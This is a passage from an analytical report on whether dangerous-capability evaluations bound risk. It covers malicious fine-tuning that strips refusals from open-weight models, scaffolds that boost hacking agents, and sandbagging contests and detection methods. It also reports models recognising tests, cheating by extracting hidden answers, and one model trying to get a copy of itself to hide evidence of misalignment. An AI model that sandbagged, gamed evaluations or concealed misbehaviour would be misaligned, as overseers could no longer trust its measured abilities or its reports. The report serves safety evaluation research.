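For an inability argument about misuse, testers only have to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who could use it after release. How well those people could do this depends on their skill, what their access lets them change, and how much time they have.

### Comparing the testers with the attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, describes such a test as a substitution. The developer replaces the people it can't trust with a testing team that is at least as dangerous, then measures what the team achieves. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all those terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled.

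The same team is less capable than the whole community of people who work on AI models in public. Clymer doesn't think this invalidates the comparison, because the testers can read whatever that community publishes, just as the terrorists can. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, it can help both sides, but the testers keep their lead only if they adopt it and run the test again. The new result is useful only if the developer can still act on it.

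Goemans and colleagues would match the amount of elicitation to the attackers in the threat model. They think limited elicitation may be enough for unskilled attackers. For sophisticated ones, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until no known method would predictably bring a large gain. This may still fall short of what a state could do, since it may have better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws. Testers can follow public leaderboards to keep up with new methods, but some attackers will keep theirs secret. To allow for the remaining gap, Goemans and colleagues would set the capability threshold conservatively.

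I think weaker elicitation is acceptable for unskilled attackers only if they have to do the elicitation themselves. A novice who can't fine-tune a model may be able to download one that an expert has already fine-tuned. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Testers therefore have to elicit the model's capabilities as well as the most skilled person whose work the attacker can obtain.

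Testers can also add so much scaffolding that they no longer measure the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model into a program with hand-written search patterns and test inputs. The combination found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a practice application. Without the hand-written parts, the model couldn't trigger any of them. Nearly all of the success came from conventional security software, which the researchers had tuned on those same nine flaws. Testers who use an elaborate scaffold should check how much it achieves without the model, or they may attribute to the model something attackers could already do.

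### Four kinds of access

| Access | What outsiders can add | For how long | How the developer can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts | Until the developer changes or withdraws the model | Add safeguards, restrict users, withdraw the model |
| Service that allows fine-tuning | The same, plus training on their own data | Until the developer closes either service | The same, plus rejecting training data or deleting tuned versions |
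| Stolen weights | Anything the thief has the skill, data and computers to do | Indefinitely | Warn people and help them defend themselves |
| Open weights | Anything anyone can do, including building on each other's work | Indefinitely | Warn people and help them defend themselves |

The developer always has its own copy of the model, so it can rerun its tests in all four situations, but it can act on a bad result much more easily in the first two.

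**Monitored service.** Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Withdrawal can be quick and complete. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

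That withdrawal followed a government order. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer acting alone has strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that harm from a new kind of attack could spread faster than monitoring can catch it. A developer that relies on retesting should therefore decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model. Withdrawal also doesn't remove an attack program that somebody has already written with the model's help.

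**Service that allows fine-tuning.** Testers of an ordinary hosted model have an advantage over its users because only the testers can fine-tune it. They lose that advantage when customers can fine-tune the model too, so they have to train it at least as well as a customer could. Limiting the amount of training data may not help much, because a few dozen examples can be enough to improve a hacking agent. Screening the data for harmful content may also be insufficient. Wallace and colleagues note that a dangerous skill can be a by-product of training for a harmless purpose, such as general science or defensive security work.

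**Stolen weights.** A thief can remove refusals, fine-tune the model and run it unmonitored. Fewer people will have it than after an open release, but anyone able to steal a well-guarded model is probably skilled and well funded. A test that assumes amateur users is therefore a poor guide to this risk, even if the developer only intends to offer a hosted service. The developer may not know about the theft. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes available to anyone, as in an open release.

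When a model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. They can also switch off any filter the developer supplied with it and train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Why one test of open weights has to cover later techniques

A developer that retests a hosted model every three months has to allow for the techniques people might discover in those three months. With open weights, the last test before release has to allow for any techniques people might discover while the model remains useful to attackers.

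At Anthropic's rough estimate of 3x a year for improvements made after training, a hosted model tested quarterly needs a safety buffer of about 1.3x, while an open model that people still use three years later needs 27x. Such improvements might well stop helping an old model before then, so the 27x is only an illustration, but the developer of an open model still has to choose a buffer that it can't correct later.

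Testers can't try elicitation techniques that don't exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight. Testers can use methods that the developer hasn't published, spend more than a likely attacker would, and leave a wide safety margin for future techniques.

An evaluation of an open model needs to account for future elicitation techniques only until other open models are clearly more capable, because after that, new techniques for the old model add little danger. This is why developers of open models often argue that a release adds little to what is already available, which is a different claim from saying that the model couldn't cause harm.

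### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made both arguments in August 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The standard version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored below the company's "High" capability level. For biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of open weights should also test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

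Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers, to train two kinds of malicious version. The first no longer refused requests, and the second also had further training in biology or hacking.

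Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fully trained malicious version scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions. They compared it with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. The malicious version beat o3 by one point on one of the researchers' own four tests and lost on the other three. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's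 model with web access. It still did worse than experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions.

Training the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges slightly raised its score on harder ones, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successes or choosing the best of several possible actions, added at most 4 points.

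OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the malicious versions did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models.

### How far the study can support an upper bound

This elicitation was much stronger than most attackers could manage at the time. But the margin in biology was thinner than "below o3" suggests. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory instructions, so the margin depended heavily on that one kind of task. OpenAI added a second test of this kind, and o3 fell short of the experts on it too.

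METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't say what they were.

In its review, METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess the risk from people with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights, which an attacker with no budget could use.

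The hacking result reassures me less about the future than about 2025. Many of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools, or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Under METR's guidelines, at least some of these would count as spurious. Wallace and colleagues attribute the failures to limits in the model's general ability to act on its own, an ability OpenAI had already trained heavily. They acknowledge that better scaffolds or more varied training data might have helped. Outsiders have had the weights since then and can keep trying.

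The comparison with other open models is easier to defend, because a technique that improves gpt-oss will often improve its rivals too. OpenAI also fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably overstated how much the release would add. But if developers keep repeating this argument, they can justify a large increase in small steps. Ten releases in a row that each raise the best open score by 3 points can each look harmless, even though they raise it by 30 in total. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers must also consider the absolute level of danger.

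### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied a much poorer attacker, with no help from human experts or stronger models. They limited the attacker to eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, at a total cost of less than $36. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. They removed ten unsolvable tasks from Intercode's 100 tasks, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the final test.

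The attacker could use the budget in five ways: making more attempts, making longer attempts, having the model revise the prompt after each failure, training the model further on its own successes, or having the model redesign its own workflow. Revising the prompt worked best, raising the success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Training on just 33 successful runs also helped, but too much training made the model's attempts less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

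Part of the improvement comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, whereas the 58% is for a single attempt. Counting several attempts is fair if the attacker can keep trying on a copy of the target. For live systems that may lock the attacker out, Wei and colleagues count only one attempt. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computation for the same gain.

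The same distinction applies to OpenAI's results. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live network.

Wei and colleagues gained much more with $36 than OpenAI did with far more expensive training because they had different starting points. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, while Wei and colleagues began with a general coding model in a basic scaffold, on tasks written for high-school students. An attacker's spending therefore doesn't predict the gain well unless we also know how much the developer has already done. The 40% figure comes from 36 test tasks and one model, so I wouldn't apply it to anything else.

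Larger budgets have produced more serious results. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. On one set of 89 command-line tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on which public scaffold it used. AgentFlow used an open model, running on 192 graphics processors for a week, to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. At the hourly price in the $36 study, that week of computing would cost about $145,000, well within the budget OpenAI assumed. An attacker would not need to change the model's weights.

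### Later tests of open models

Meta took a more limited approach in September 2025, when *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that its new coding model added no frontier risks beyond those already present. Meta released the weights. It had left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption fails for open weights because one expert can fine-tune the model and publish the result for everyone else. The conclusion may still be right if fine-tuning could improve existing open models just as much, but Meta would have had to argue for that.

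The most informative public test of a leading open model in 2026 came from two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16 and planned to release as open weights by July 27. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open model for hacking as of June, had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5.

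Forkast reports that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The agencies judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

A developer could not easily argue that such a release adds nothing to what open models can already do. The steps vary in difficulty, but six more is a clear advance. These scores are also only a lower bound on what people could achieve with the weights, for the same reasons as in OpenAI's study. The eleven days planned between launch and open release were less than the month that METR's protocol allows for a full evaluation, let alone the time needed for a serious attempt at malicious training.

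### Can a few testers stand in for many users?

There will always be fewer testers than users, but a developer can give testers advantages that users lack, most commonly a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Whether this makes up for their smaller number depends on what users would be searching for.

Testers who have a model without refusals don't need to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals. Even if a million users found a jailbreak that worked perfectly, it would only give them a model that does what they ask, which the testers already have. Many jailbreaks also make the answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaking lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. A model without refusals therefore gives a good upper bound on what users can get by jailbreaking, as long as the training that removed the refusals didn't damage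 the model's abilities.

The same version gives the testers little or no advantage in finding a better scaffold or a better way to divide up a task. There the amount of searching matters. Suppose every hour of work has the same small chance of finding a useful trick, and outsiders are 95% likely to find it eventually. Ten testers work for four weeks, or 1,600 hours in total, and better tools make each of their hours worth ten of an outsider's. With these invented numbers, the testers' own chance of finding the trick is:

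| Outsiders | Total hours | Chance that the testers find it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people for 300 hours each | 1,500 | Over 99% |
| 1,000 people for 50 hours each | 50,000 | 62% |
| 100,000 people for 20 hours each | 2 million | 2% |

The testers would need a 1,250-to-one advantage to match the largest group. Real searches are less regular than this, because people repeat each other's failures and an expert may immediately see what thousands of amateurs miss. But a tenfold advantage is clearly enough against a small group working in secret and far too little against a large public community.

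Fine-tuning gives testers a bigger advantage when users can't do it, but it doesn't always help more than a better scaffold. OpenAI's extra training in hacking barely changed the score, whereas AgentFlow found a fourfold difference between scaffolds using the same model. Testers should therefore combine their special access with the best scaffolds that outsiders have published.

On a hosted service, the developer can make it easier for testers to stay ahead of users by testing more often. The testers then only have to outdo what users could find before the next test, and in each new test they can use any elicitation methods that have become public. This can give a reasonable upper bound on what a small group of attackers could do, provided that the group has no private method that is much better and the developer acts on the results.

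Testers lose most of their advantages over attackers as soon as a model's weights are released. Anyone can make a version that doesn't refuse, and anyone with enough money can fine-tune it. The developer may still have better training methods, as OpenAI did, but other people will eventually learn or reinvent those methods and can apply them to the same weights, even years later. So even if the testers elicited more from the model than any attacker could at the time, they can't guarantee that their score will remain an upper bound on its capability.

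## When the model itself holds back

Poor prompts, small token budgets and broken tools lower a model's score whatever the test is for. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model, can be much more selective. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a model that deliberately does badly on dangerous-capability tests and so gets a "medium risk" rating, although its hacking abilities pose a "very high risk".

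A safety buffer based on past elicitation gaps doesn't cover a model that fails on purpose. If the model tries hard at ordinary programming but holds back on attacks, the gap could be two points on programming and fifty on attacks. More elicitation effort may not shrink the gap either, since extra tokens only help a model that is trying to use them.

In the earlier example, a failed test with careful elicitation lowered the chance that the model has the dangerous ability from 20% to about 1%. If a model with the ability has a 10% chance of sandbagging successfully, the failed test lowers the chance of the ability only to 3.5%. Even with perfect ordinary elicitation, it would fall only to 2.4%.

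A model can underperform in this way without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer could cause it by accident. Shallow training to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide that knowledge, and training against refusals may stop a model from refusing openly but not from silently underperforming. A malicious developer could also cause underperformance deliberately to fool outside evaluators.

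### Evidence that a model isn't sandbagging

In his post for Redwood Research, Clymer gives developers two ways to argue that sandbagging hasn't spoiled a test. They can argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag, or that training it on similar tasks would have removed the behaviour.

A model is unlikely to sandbag if it can't work out how. Clymer thinks most people would immediately see a reason to sandbag, as a prisoner would if the warden asked him to demonstrate how to escape. At the time of writing, Clymer thought models were only just becoming capable of such reasoning and probably couldn't do it reliably.

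Scaling trends can also provide evidence of sandbagging. A model that starts to sandbag may score noticeably below the trend set by earlier models, since matching the trend would require knowing the predicted score. But a shortfall is only noticeable if the trend is smooth, and for many capabilities it isn't.

The model's profile of strengths and weaknesses is a third source. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so odd failures on easy ones are suspicious. Sandbagging is difficult because a dip on only a few tasks is easier to see, while the developer's ordinary training is likely to remove a weakness that spans many. The check works badly for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as Clymer's example of a model altering its own internal activity to fool a detector. Nobody could tell whether a low score on that ability was too low.

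Psychologists have a sharper check for patients who may be faking a memory problem. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, 17 or fewer correct answers would be suspicious. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models instructed to underperform, and it didn't work. The models tended to favour certain answer positions regardless of the question, which keeps the score near 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly. That pattern could also reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose, but a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate an honest pattern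 too.

### Training the behaviour away

If a developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. For this to work, a model that sandbags on the test tasks must also sandbag on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour. Clymer thinks each condition can fail.

A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may never do so during training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and picks five at random for training. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that training doesn't include that task. If it sandbags on three, the chance that training includes none of them is about 8%. Clymer worries about this narrow sandbagging because some abilities, such as secretly cooperating with other AI systems, are strategically much more important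 than others.

Developers also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because training on tasks too similar to the test can teach the model a skill it didn't have. But the more the two sets differ, the easier it is for a model to sandbag on only one of them. A model may even detect that a human wrote the demonstrations it is trained to imitate, and resume sandbagging when it generates its own text.

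The training signal fails to discourage holding back when people can't demonstrate or recognise the best strategy. If a human expert succeeds at 40% of the tasks and the model could succeed at 70%, training the model to imitate the expert doesn't penalise it for succeeding at only 40%. Training on human grades has the same problem if the graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best one.

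Models can do things that human testers struggle to judge or demonstrate before they are better than people overall. A model might recognise the owner of an anonymous social media account from the writing style, which a human tester in a hurry probably could not do. It may also do best with methods that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Developers can partly make up for this by giving people much more time, such as a week to judge or demonstrate something an agent does in five minutes.

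Even a good training signal may not remove sandbagging. Clymer expects supervised training, in which the model learns from correct examples, to remove simple sandbagging quickly, because a few examples are enough to remove refusals. But if a model sandbags on only one training task in 1,000, stopping it raises the average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is a very weak signal for training, and the remaining sandbagging matters if a single success could cause great harm.

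Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward strategies the model tries. If the model takes the successful approach once in a million attempts, a training run with 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of including it. Clymer thinks people can often get around this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model carries it out properly, but they have to think of the strategy first. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden ability of some purpose-built models, while supervised training on good examples succeeded.

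OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so its result depends on the model having made a real effort during training. But training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful hacking attempts also added little, which is some evidence against a hidden hacking ability.

### A contest between evaluators and sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a blind contest to test how well evaluators handle models that hold back. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, held back, meaning each could score at least 10 points higher on some test than it normally did. The other three did not, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

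A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. They had results from tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe, and could compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

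| Model | What it really did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, slightly worse than expected from tossing a coin. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It probably exaggerated its estimates, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to catch a sandbagging model.

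Reading transcripts led the team to miss Cedar, which was holding back, and to suspect Yew, which was honest. Yew was just a copy of the weaker comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but it looked like a larger model, so the team had expected more from it. Prompting was no better at identifying the model that held back, because Cedar gained less from new prompts than some honest models did, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score.

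The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

Fine-tuning a model on a single correct solution to a task from the test worked best. It brought Cedar up to at least its full known ability, revealing that it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test, the only one where Oak held back. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training Oak on the other tests had no such effect, which shows how Clymer's argument would fail for a model that holds back on only some tests. Training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden ability and lowered most of their scores.

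Some honest models also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because they could copy the winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way.

These false alarms make it hard to tell whether a model is sandbagging. They matter much less for an inability argument, because the developer can use the higher score without knowing why it rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers, for now, to train models on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging. They say that reliable detection needs further research.

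Their advice is hardest to follow for open-ended work, such as research, where nobody may be able to write a reference solution. All the tests in the contest had clear right answers. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions may also disrupt how a reasoning model works. Taylor and colleagues warn that models built to sandbag may be easier to correct than models that sandbag without having been built to. They also had too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate how often each method would succeed.

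### Models that recognise tests

To sandbag only on tests, a model must be able to distinguish them from real use, and recent models often can. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two OpenAI researchers published a comparison of six models on a safety test and in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

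The safety test measured whether models respect warnings. They did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use, so they looked less safe than they were. Their success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed its purpose correctly, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. If models react this way to capability tests, the error could go in either direction, and a developer couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the score.

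Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

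*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

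Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, according to Constantin (2026), *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. It is less clear how fast this ability is growing, because different measures can give conflicting results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, but that another of the company's measures gave the opposite result.

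These results don't show that the models hide dangerous abilities, but they make it harder for a developer to argue that its model couldn't sandbag. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also looked for sandbagging directly by having a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, but Mowshowitz doubts that developers can count on this in future. If a check of this size finds nothing, it puts the rate of openly stated sandbagging below about 0.3%, but it can't put a limit on silent sandbagging, which is what Cedar did.

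### When the score depends on how evaluators count cheating

Cheating causes a related problem, because evaluators can't tell from the result whether the model could have done the task without cheating. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

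| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

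If evaluators count cheating as failure, they may miss that the model could have done the task honestly. If they count it as success, they credit the model with tasks it did not actually solve. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

The standard estimate is below the 32-hour threshold from the earlier example, but its confidence interval extends above it. The other two estimates are well above the threshold. Depending on how cheating is counted, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That difference is more than four and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. It is also larger than the example's entire safety buffer, which was a factor of 16.

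A developer claiming that such a model is below a threshold should therefore show that the claim holds however evaluators count the cheating, or close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. Google's experts could decide how to treat Gemini 3 Pro's two unintended solutions by reading the transcripts, but that is much harder when cheating affects many of the longest tasks.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This judgment is reasonable, but it is weakest for models that jump ahead of the trend or also hold back on the other benchmarks, which are the models that matter most here. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says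 the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

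## How an underestimate carries through a safety case

A score that underestimates a model's ability undermines a safety case equally whether a poor scaffold caused it or the model held back. The safety case rests on the score as evidence that the model can't do a task, and its higher-level claims depend on that evidence.

### One low score in the cyber template

In the example from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the model can't make this person as effective at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

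Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the practice challenges, and the model solves 12% with one basic prompt. The table shows how that score carries through the argument.

| Claim, from the bottom up | Status if elicitation was weak |
|---|---|
| The model scored below apprentice level | True |
| Evaluators drew out as much ability as this attacker could | False |
| The model can't do the proxy tasks at apprentice level | Unsupported |
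| The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level against infrastructure | Unsupported |
| The model wouldn't make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack | Unsupported |
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported |

Weak elicitation defeats the claim in the second row. The template defines ordinary weak elicitation as less effort than the attacker in the threat model could foreseeably make. One basic prompt clearly meets that definition, since the large improvement in a hacking agent cost $36, less than 4% of this attacker's budget.

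The labels come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied it to this same template. A confirmed doubt makes a claim false if it directly contradicts the claim, and unsupported if it only removes the grounds for it. Every claim above an unsupported one, including the top-level claim, becomes unsupported too. A doubt that has been neither confirmed nor dismissed has the same effect, so a developer can't save its conclusion by leaving the question of elicitation open.

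A bad test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. With better elicitation it might score 15% or 45%. Weak elicitation also doesn't undermine the evidence that the tasks are well chosen or the plan to monitor for new kinds of attack. But the template requires all of its claims to hold, so strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another.

A single weak test can also undermine conclusions about attacks it never covered. If the result for the easiest threat model loses its support, so does the inference that harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.

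### What a failed test is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest checking how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure they give is

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)],

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. For an inability argument, *E* is the model's failure on the test and *C* is the claim that it lacks the dangerous ability. If the test never raises a false alarm, a model without the ability always fails, and the ratio inside the brackets is 1 divided by the chance that the test misses a dangerous model. The failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio.

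The table starts from a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of one to four.

| Evidence | Odds divided by | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 20% |
| One failed test that detects danger 95% of the time | 20 | 1.2% |
| One failed test that detects danger half the time | 2 | 11% |
| Five of the weaker tests, with independent errors | 32 | 0.8% |
| Five of the weaker tests, all with the same flaw | 2 | 11% |

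Five mediocre tests can be more useful than one good test, but only if they miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. If the same flaw makes all five miss a dangerous model, the four extra tests add no evidence of safety.

A suite of tests run on one scaffold is much closer to the bottom row. Suppose the scaffold deletes the output of earlier commands when the model's context fills up. The model will then lose track of its work on every long challenge, whether about websites, encryption or networks. All these failures have one cause, even though the suite covers different subjects. Meta's cyber tests showed how much one poor scaffold can hide. A tight token budget or sandbagging by the model can also affect a whole suite at once.

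In practice, some of the error is shared and some is specific to each test. The shared error sets a floor on the chance that the model is dangerous, however many tests it fails. If that chance is initially 20%, the floor is 2.4% when a shared flaw has a 10% chance of hiding the danger from every test, and 9.1% when it has a 40% chance. Evaluators can lower the floor only by changing what the tests have in common. A second scaffold built by another team is a good start, though it helps less if both teams copied the same design.

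Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a case that supports safety-critical software both by testing it and by proving that it matches its specification. If the specification is wrong, testers may well be judging the results against a wrong standard too. Littlewood and Wright were therefore sceptical that two arguments, each giving 90% confidence, together give 99%. That increase would cut the doubt to a tenth of its earlier level, but in one plausible example the second argument cut it only to a third.

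They also found that extra evidence in favour of a claim can sometimes reduce confidence in it. The same can happen with capability tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the set-up is broken and makes every model fail everything. In a working set-up, a dangerous model passes both a hard test and an easy one, while a harmless model always fails the hard test but passes the easy one 90% of the time. If the chance that a model is dangerous is 20% before testing, a failure on the hard test lowers it to 2.4%. If the model then fails the easy test as well, the chance rises to about 12%, because a broken set-up is now the most likely explanation for the failures.

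Agreement between judges has the same weakness as agreement between tests. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely each doubt listed in the cyber template was to prove justified. They estimated 73% for the doubt that attackers' training data would undermine the evaluation, 62% for the doubt that developers can't see all the improvements others make to models, and 19% for the doubt that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, these estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure was well calibrated on a selected set of forecasting questions, but 50 copies of one model share its blind spots, so the consistency of their estimates is little evidence that they are right.

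### How much doubt the argument can bear

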